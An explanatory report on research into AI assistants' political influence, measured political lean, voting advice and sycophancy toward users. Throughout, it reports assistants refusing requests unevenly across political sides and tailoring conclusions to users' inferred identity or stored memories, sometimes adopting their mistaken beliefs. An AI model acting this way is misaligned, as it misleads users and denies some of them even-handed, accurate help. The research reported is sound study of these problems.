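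An assistant can also influence people without anyone intending it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests for a curriculum that covered ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

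Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Readers averaged 3.67 when the researchers had deliberately given the summaries a liberal framing, and 3.36 when the framing was conservative. The liberal framing shifted the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. The effect of the ordinary summaries was too small to detect within any one of these groups.

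The comparison shows that the two texts affected readers differently, but not which was closer to neutral. The researchers measured opinions straight after people read the texts. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that the team chose events most people know little about, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. It is unknown whether such small effects add up over many uses.

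Much of the news, like the Seattle strike, concerns things most people have no opinion about yet. An assistant's summary may be the first account they read of a new bill, for example, so what the summary emphasises could matter more than it would in a debate about abortion or Donald Trump. Such effects could support either the convergence view or the control view, depending on whether assistants share a slant and who decides what it is.

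### Warnings and distrust

A short warning can make people much harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. A chatbot then argued with participants about housing or another political issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning.

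The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. The chatbots nearly always argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Some of the movement that Orchinik and Rand counted as persuasion was probably this shift toward milder answers, which no warning could have prevented.

The warning did not noticeably reduce people's general trust in AI. Whether it would help outside an experiment is less certain. Participants read it immediately before a conversation that really was one-sided, but a notice shown above every answer for months would probably become easy to ignore.

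Distrust can also make accurate information less persuasive. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The stronger version of this message also included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to talk participants out of the belief.

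Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply ignoring ChatGPT.

The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. This is a problem for the convergence view, because politicians who call an assistant biased could make their supporters less willing to accept its corrections, even accurate ones. But ChatGPT still changed many minds after the stronger message, so such attacks would weaken its influence but not remove it.

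## Whether assistants favour one political side

People accept fewer of an assistant's corrections after hearing that it is biased against their party, so it matters whether the accusation is true. A model has a political lean if its answers systematically favour one side on a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because different tests of similar models give conflicting results, sometimes even about which side the models favour.

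### Four ways to measure a lean

The oldest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. The model has to agree or disagree with each statement, and the researcher places its answers on a left-right scale. The test is easy to run and repeat, but users rarely ask an assistant just to agree or disagree with a statement. A model that picks "agree" when forced to choose might give a balanced account in answer to an open question.

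Researchers can also ask open questions and grade the written answers for signs of bias, such as loaded words or missing arguments. This is closer to real use, but somebody has to decide what a fair answer looks like. The grader is often another language model, which may have the same bias.

In a paired-request test, the researcher makes the same request on behalf of two opposing sides and compares the responses, so the test doesn't need a reference answer. But two opposing policies may not have equally good evidence behind them, in which case a fair model might give unequal answers.

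Finally, researchers can show answers to supporters of both parties and ask which way the answers slant. This measures the slant that users notice, which affects whether they trust the assistant. But people may see slant in a fact that embarrasses their side, and they are unlikely to notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard.

In a paired test, a researcher might ask a model 20 times for a persuasive essay in favour of raising immigration and 20 times for one in favour of cutting it. The scores below are invented to show how the test works.

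| Measure | Raise immigration | Cut immigration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| Quality of argument (0 to 10) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Hedging (sentences per essay that concede a point) | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Refusals out of 20 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

All four differences favour raising immigration. One topic is not enough to show an overall lean, so the researcher would repeat the test with taxes, guns and many other topics. If the differences favoured the left on some topics and the right on others, the model would be inconsistent but might have no overall lean. A model that refused all 40 requests would show no difference between the sides, so a good test measures how helpful the answers are as well as how balanced they are.

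### What the questionnaires found

Most early studies used questionnaires and put most models left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several of them. In 2024, Rozado gave 24 models eleven political tests, and most gave left-of-centre answers. The same year, Yang and colleagues found that 76% of 43 models preferred the Democrats in the American presidential race. In 2025, Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, tested the leading models of the time on 2,500 political statements. All scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

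The result also holds for somewhat newer models. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

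But these scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' answers to such questionnaires change when someone rewords the questions. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved to the Republican side when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.

Results also depend on the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports a test of 66 models on two sets of Swiss questions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find like-minded candidates, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On measures from Swiss referendums, their answers shifted towards centre and centre-right parties, and two models voted no whichever side had proposed the measure. The study suggests that models may agree with progressive principles but not support the policies once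 they are given the costs and counterarguments. A preference for existing policies, like the one six chatbots showed in the earlier test of policy trade-offs, could also explain part of the shift, because a no vote usually leaves the law as it is.

### How Americans rate the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 assessments.

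People who rated the political slant of AI models saw nearly all of them as leaning left. Many Democrats agreed, and one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

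The most persuasive part of this result is that Democrats also saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, they might simply have been objecting to answers they disliked. Still, the ratings cannot show whether an answer seemed slanted because it was unfair or because the facts favoured one side.

When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, people saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. An operator can therefore reduce the perceived slant with a short instruction in the system prompt, which supports the control view. These results don't show whether the answers were still as useful.

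### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. Each company tested its own models, chose the standard and used one of its own models as the main grader, so each had an interest in the result and considerable influence over it.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The questions on immigration ranged from a calm one about the role of the border to an angry one that called migrants an invasion. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's anger, stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

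On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'. Even the answers OpenAI had prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Emotional questions produced the most bias, especially those written from a liberal point of view.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be as high as 1% if one response in a hundred is political. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the estimate would also allow for up to 1.8 million biased responses a week. The evaluation left out web search, so it provides little evidence about how ChatGPT answers questions about the day's news.

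Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the responses to each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter.

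Two rivals finished slightly ahead of Claude, so the grader evidently did not favour its maker's model by much. But the conditions were unequal, because Claude had a system prompt telling it to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says these prompts can noticeably change the scores.

When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same responses, it agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. Agreement between models does not prove that they are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

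### Newer models and subtler differences

An independent comparison, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026), was much less favourable to the companies. Most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The researchers tested newer models on 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, asking each model to argue for and against both topics in a pair.

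GPT-5.5 gave each model two scores, one for helpfulness and one for balance of tone. It judged helpfulness from each response separately. For balance of tone, it compared the responses in each pair, looking for 38 techniques such as adding caveats for only one side. When GPT-5.5 itself was asked to criticise Christianity, for example, it listed many harms and blamed them on the religion and its institutions. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and blamed particular governments, movements and interpretations. A reader who saw only one of these responses might not notice anything wrong.

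The researchers also reran Anthropic's test. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Model | Balance of tone | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Gemini and GPT did well on Anthropic's test but poorly on tone because the tests measure different things. A model can put equal effort into both essays and still word them differently. Phan and colleagues' measure of tone is also very strict and can penalise a model for reporting real differences between two presidents or two religions. The team was also promoting its own training method, and a small model it had trained with that method scored higher than all the commercial ones. GPT-5.5 was both one of the models tested and a judge, but the ranking stayed the same when other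 models were the judges.

Grok's results are hard to interpret. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's original test and Grok 4.3 scored 53% in the rerun, though differences in set-up may account for part of the drop. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores for tone and helpfulness of any commercial model that Phan and colleagues tested. These percentages also don't show which side a model favours, since unequal treatment in either direction lowers the score. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some evaluations that place Grok on the left with most other models and one that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. If the differences between versions are real, one company's assistant can change a lot between releases, as we would expect under the control view.

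When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' answers became more balanced in tone but less helpful by about the same amount.

### Where a lean could come from

Training text is one plausible source of political bias in assistants. Feng and colleagues (2023) traced such biases from training text into models' later behaviour. Companies train on similar text, which would help explain why so many of their models lean the same way.

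Post-training seems to add to models' left-wing lean. Potter and colleagues (2024) found that 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, more strongly after post-training. Human raters often score answers at this stage and may reward those that match their own politics. But post-training also includes examples and rules from the developer, so this result does not show that the raters caused the change. Fulay and colleagues (2024) found that training models to be truthful also moved them to the left, so some of the lean might appear even if no rater preferred left-wing answers.

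Developers can also shape a model's politics directly. Anthropic has trained Claude on written descriptions of the character it wants Claude to have. One says that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models, which only their developers can modify, gave more culturally progressive answers than open-weight ones. That might reflect developers' choices, but the two groups also differ in other ways, such as size and developer.

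The best evidence about developers shows that a company could remove or create a political lean at low cost. Rozado found that a small amount of extra training could move a model to almost any political position. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 training prompts to raise a small open-weight model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. These results do not show that any company chose the lean its models have now.

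### What neutral would mean

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall points out that the Trump administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without explaining how to define or measure it. Neutrality could mean staying at the midpoint between the parties, reflecting the balance of public opinion, or following experts where they agree.

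Most academic economists think tax cuts do not pay for themselves. Suppose one party says they do, the other says they don't, and 60% of the public believes they do. An answer that gives both parties' arguments equal space is neutral by the midpoint standard, but it makes a claim that most experts reject look like an open question. An answer of "usually not" agrees with the experts, but supporters of the first party will probably see it as slanted. An answer that gives 60% of its space to the popular view reflects public opinion but fails the other two standards.

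Each standard has problems. The midpoint between parties shifts whenever a party changes its positions, and a country with many parties may not have an obvious one. Public opinion differs between countries that use the same assistant, and the majority can be wrong about facts. Experts can estimate how an immigration bill would affect wages, but their expertise doesn't settle whether the bill is fair.

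Phan and colleagues trained their model to write answers halfway between a left-wing and a right-wing example, but they admit that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people could agree on. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who discuss a policy before making recommendations. Those views would be closer to informed public opinion, but in the version they describe, language models play the citizens, so the simulated citizens might share the models' biases.

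Some definitions of neutrality combine the standards. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* requires a neutral article to cover all significant viewpoints in proportion, without exaggerating fringe views or presenting seriously contested claims as facts. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". Both definitions are sensible, but someone has to decide which views are fringe and when a consensus exists.

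These choices affect what the test results mean. Paired requests mostly reward treating the two sides alike, while comparisons with survey answers use public opinion as the standard. None of the main tests above checks whether a model follows expert opinion. If experts on some subject are to the left of the public, an assistant that follows the experts, as Williams hopes, will appear to lean left. A measured lean therefore doesn't by itself refute the convergence view, though it may still make Republicans trust the assistant less.

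### Asking whom to vote for

Some voters ask an assistant to help them choose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the persuasion researcher David Rand gave one an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum and asked which candidate matched him best. In 2024, OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when asked. But Atkinson and Saproza (2026) write in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed.

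The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots against two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the shares at 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or three smaller parties first, even when a voter's views matched one of those parties exactly.

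In these results, the chatbots seem to have identified which side a voter was on and then named the best-known party on that side. A single left-wing lean cannot explain this pattern. The authority warned that it gives a highly polarised picture of Dutch politics. The pattern is also evidence against the convergence view, since a moderate voter who followed the advice could end up supporting a more extreme party.

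Atkinson and Saproza's German study is larger and used a newer model. They took the answers of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked Gemini 3 Flash which party each should have chosen. They gave Gemini each person's position on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate, on scales from 1 to 11, and how important that person considered each issue, from 1 to 5.

For comparison, the researchers calculated each voter's distance from every party. On each issue, they multiplied the gap between the voter's position and the party's by the importance the voter gave the issue, then added the results. For a voter at 9 on immigration who rates the issue 5 for importance, a party at 7 is 10 points away on that issue and a party at 4 is 25 points away. The best match is the party with the lowest total. The parties' positions came from a survey of political scientists.

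Gemini chose the best-matching party for just under 70% of voters. If voters had taken its advice, just over half would have moved to a party that matched them better than the one they had voted for, while just over 12% would have moved to one that matched them worse. The average improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. This is encouraging because ordinary voting aids mainly reach people who already follow politics.

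Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% under the researchers' formula. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the political scientists do.

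The test covered only three issues, and few users would describe their politics to an assistant in numbers. But it shows that a model's answers to political questionnaires are a poor guide to its voting advice. A model could agree with left-wing statements and still recommend far-right parties to too many voters if it is wrong about the parties' positions.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June on voting rules in ten American states, many of which had recent rule changes or disputes. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or wrong, close to the 13.9% in the October test before the midterms. Another 16% left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% to 66% of the time.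 Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

In a separate test, Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That test also covered election news, so the two error rates are not directly comparable.

When De la Fuente and colleagues asked their questions in Spanish instead of English, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. An assistant can therefore disadvantage some voters without leaning towards any party, and if those voters mostly support one side, the errors could lose that side votes. However, in both languages the models usually rejected false or misleading claims about matters such as voting machines and postal ballots, and in English no model endorsed more than 4% of them.

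## Whether assistants tell users what they already believe

An assistant that looks balanced on average can still give each user a one-sided answer. If liberals get liberal answers and conservatives get conservative ones, the average score may be in the center even though nobody receives a centrist answer. The view that assistants flatter users by telling them what they already believe depends on how often this happens.

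An assistant's answer can come to match a user's politics in three ways. The user may word the question one-sidedly ("Why does the immigration bill ignore border security?") or state an opinion before asking. The assistant may also infer the user's politics from a profile or saved memories, even when the question is neutral. Users can reword a question, but they may not know what the assistant has inferred about them.

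Some tailoring is harmless. An assistant can use the user's language, skip what an expert already knows, or concentrate on topics that interest someone, without changing what it says about the world. Suppose a café owner who has often complained about high taxes asks whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Here are two invented answers:

- "Usually not. If a tax cut lets you buy a second oven, you may sell more and pay tax on the extra profit. But growth like that rarely replaces all the revenue the government gave up."
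- "They often do. If a tax cut lets you buy a second oven, you may sell more and pay tax on the extra profit. Growth like that can replace the revenue the government gave up."

Both answers use the café as an example, which is ordinary tailoring. The second also changes the conclusion to one the café owner would like and most academic economists reject. A nurse who wants higher taxes should get the same "usually not", perhaps with an example about extra shifts. An assistant's choice of which facts to include is harder to judge. If the café owner hears only about growth and the nurse only about hospital budgets, every sentence may be true, but they will form different impressions of the same policy.

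### Why training favours agreement

Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that assistants can learn to agree with users without anyone intending it. During post-training, a model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so this process teaches the assistant to agree with users.

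Suppose a user writes, "I think this bill is a disaster. What would it do?" One answer lists costs and benefits, while another lists only costs. If raters choose the second answer 55% of the time, the reward model will score it slightly higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, so a slight preference among raters can become a regular pattern in its answers, even in a product without advertising.

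Developers also write rules for political answers, which can counteract an assistant's tendency to agree with users. Developers disclose only part of how they train assistants, so outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a particular answer.

### One-sided questions

In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao reported two experiments on how people search for information about contested subjects. People who searched by talking to a language model asked more questions aimed at supporting their existing views than people who used ordinary web search. They also showed more selective exposure, and their opinions became more polarised. A chatbot that reinforced the user's view could make this worse. Adding references, or using a chatbot that challenged the user, did little to reduce selective exposure.

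These results suggest that even a neutral model can give users one-sided information because of the questions they choose to ask. Later research has looked at how much the model itself adds to this one-sidedness.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others began from opposing assumptions, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. Answers shifted in the direction of the question's slant. On a five-point scale, the average difference between answers to the two versions was 0.74 points for loaded terms and 1.14 points for assumptions. The result for assumptions is harder to interpret, because a model may just be discussing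 the claim in the question.

Loaded terms alone made the seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. When the closed models wrote answers in their own words, as they do for ordinary users, they switched in only 1.2% of pairs. But opposing assumptions moved these written answers by 0.70 to 1.79 points. In commercial assistants, loaded terms therefore probably affect answers less than loaded assumptions do.

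A one-sided question can also affect the search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with non-political questions and artificial document collections that supported a right answer and a wrong one equally. Suggesting the wrong answer before the search reduced accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. The models mostly adopted the wrong answer and did not become more hesitant. They may have favoured evidence that agreed with the user, or just repeated the user's words in their searches. The search tool matched words, so the test could not separate these explanations.

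### Stated opinions

Timoneda studied the opinions that six assistants stated in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their views over several messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The users differed only in their randomly assigned views. Two models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

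The averages below include only answers that took a position.

| Assistant | Answers that took no position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

GPT gave strongly liberal users a liberal answer and strongly conservative users something close to a compromise. Grok rarely took a position, but when it did, it gave strong conservatives their own view and liberals a more restrictive view than their own. Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else.

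Answers that described both sides without choosing one also count here as taking no position. Many people would consider such an answer right on abortion, so a high figure in the first column is not necessarily a fault. It is a problem, though, if an assistant gives balanced answers to some users and opinions to others.

These results give a rough estimate of b, which measures how far an answer shifts towards the user in the simple model of convergence and flattery. GPT's answers to its most conservative and most liberal users were 3.58 points apart. If those users' own views were at 0 and 10, b was about 0.36. On the same assumption, b was about 0.8 for DeepSeek when it took a position. The scripted users may have been less extreme, which would make b higher. On these estimates, the assistants shifted towards their users but mostly gave answers less extreme than the users' own views, which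 in the simple model would still bring opinions on the issue closer together.

The assistants agreed with users most readily when little was at stake. All six moved towards the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so they could follow users on any subject. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept their positions whatever the user thought, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Timoneda concludes that developers choose to restrain assistants on politics, which supports the control view.

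Agreement can also build up during a conversation. DeepSeek and Mistral leaned further towards the user's view with each statement the user made about abortion, before the user had asked a question. A test that scores one reply to one message would miss this.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how much both people and the chatbot shifted their positions. They recruited 266 people to consider topics such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some read a statement opposing their view, while others debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose them. The researchers also gave GPT-4o some debaters' personal details and answers to earlier questions.

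| Condition | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | None |
| Debated the ordinary chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

These changes are measured on a five-point scale and count movement in either direction. People who debated a chatbot changed their views only slightly more than those who read a statement, while the chatbots usually moved towards the person's view. The personalised chatbot moved further than the ordinary one, but participants did not rate it as significantly more sycophantic.

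However, Jiang and colleagues had assigned the chatbot the opposite view, so some of its shift may have been a return to its usual position. An assistant with no assigned view does not have as far to shift.

### Political identity without a stated opinion

A user's identity and opinions usually come together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated them by giving 13 models a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. The models commented on 450 short news items that contained evidence for both sides. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

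All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. But the models that shifted most in response to identity were often hard to sway with a stated opinion. When Kimi K2.5 was given only users' identity, the gap between its shifts for right-wing and left-wing users was 15.8 points. When it was given only their opinion, the gap was 5.2 points in the opposite direction. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gaps were 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion, both towards the user's side. A test based only on stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi look unlikely to tell users what they already believe.

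Giving a model both the user's political identity and their opinion had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects. When the two conflicted, some models' answers shifted toward the stereotype of the identity rather than the stated opinion. If a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, answers from Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B moved about seven points to the right. Such a user would get an answer that neither matched their opinion nor met a neutral standard.

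The models also omitted one side's facts more often when they were given information about the user. They did so in 9% of comments with no such information, 20% when given the user's identity and 28% when given the user's opinion.

The set-up may exaggerate the effect of identity. The instructions asked each model for an opinion and described the reader's background, which could look like a request to tailor the comment. Most of the models were also open-weight, and the study did not include Claude or Gemini.

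Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested two commercial models by putting short user biographies before survey questions. On the five-point scale, answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects than stated ideology. An assistant that knows only a user's age and education may therefore adjust its political answers very little.

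Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the left-wing lean models show on questionnaires may partly reflect agreement with the kind of person they infer is asking.

Karadal and Kekülluoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested the version of inference closest to everyday use. They gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination typical of Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party. They supplied these views either through custom instructions, a setting where users describe themselves, or through ChatGPT's memory. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects.

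The answers often covered the same themes but gave different reasons. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended securing the border to the user whose custom instructions expressed Republican views, and clean energy to the one whose instructions expressed Democratic views. All the versions said voter registration was necessary, but only those for the Republican user left out problems with the current system.

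When Karadal and Kekülluoğlu asked for three news articles, the stories varied from day to day but not with the user's politics. This is mildly reassuring about daily briefings, but an agent that learns from ratings of past stories might behave differently.

The study was small, and answers varied widely by chance. By one measure of shared vocabulary, the answers for the Republican user with memory were at least as similar to those for the Democratic user with memory as to those for the Republican user with custom instructions. The themes suggest that ChatGPT tailored its reasons, but the study cannot show how often it does so.

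### What memory adds

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a user's saved beliefs could distort the answer to an objective question. Forty of these cases involved ideology. The median failure rate across models was about 98%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-4o and 87.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed every case.

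These rates do not describe ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if even one of three answers was sycophantic. If the three answers were independent, GPT-5.2 could have been sycophantic in as few as 26% of individual answers. Still, turning memory off substantially reduced the failures, so memory made the problem worse.

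The way a system stores memories also affects how often it adopts a user's mistaken beliefs. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared models that could read an entire earlier conversation with models that received only short memories extracted from it. In that conversation, the user had expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's mistaken one 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with memories from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

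Extraction often saves the user's claim without the assistant's correction. Suppose a user says an immigration bill gives free houses to new arrivals, and the assistant explains that it does not. If the system saves only "believes the bill gives free houses to new arrivals", the assistant's next answer starts from the mistake. When users in the test conversations admitted their error, the sycophancy rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

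In *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), memory had a similar effect on other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting users' factual mistakes fell from 88.6 out of 100 without memory to between 56 and 62 with it. Most of this evidence comes from non-political subjects and from memory systems that researchers added themselves. It makes the flattery view more plausible for personal agents, but does not show how often memory in ChatGPT or Claude changes a political answer.

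### Countermeasures and newer models

In its published rules, OpenAI tells its models not to have an agenda, and Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed. Timoneda points out that neither company's guidance on political answers covers how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. The companies' published bias tests also vary the slant of the request but not the identity of the user, so they could miss flattery based on a user's profile or a long conversation.

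ChatGPT users can delete saved memories or turn the feature off, but this also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same trade-off when they gave models only the memories most similar to the question. The strictest filter reduced sycophancy from 88% to 14% of cases, but the models failed to use helpful memories properly 97% of the time, up from 20%.

Bensal and colleagues cut sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8% by replacing extracted memories with summaries that included both sides of the conversation. This did not make the model worse at recalling facts. A warning that memories might contain mistaken opinions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5%. Summaries may work less well over a long history, because the system they tested had no way to reconcile old summaries with new ones.

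Newer models do not consistently do better. GPT-5.2 resisted stored beliefs more often than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.5 still gave liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Reducing flattery for one side can therefore leave an assistant less even-handed than before.

### What agreement does to users' beliefs

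Most of these studies measure what assistants write, and few measure how months of agreeable answers affect users. Sharma, Liao and Xiao found more polarised opinions after conversational search, but in controlled experiments rather than months of ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues ran short trials and found no measurable difference between how a chatbot instructed to agree with users and the ordinary version affected users' beliefs. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but their assistant argued against the users' views, so the results cannot show what eight weeks of agreement would do.

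The evidence so far supports the flattery view's claim about answers much better than its claim about polarization. Assistants adapt to their users, and memory can make this worse. But the estimates of b from Timoneda's results do not show assistants taking more extreme positions than their users, and nobody has measured whether regular agreement makes people surer of their views or more hostile to the other side.

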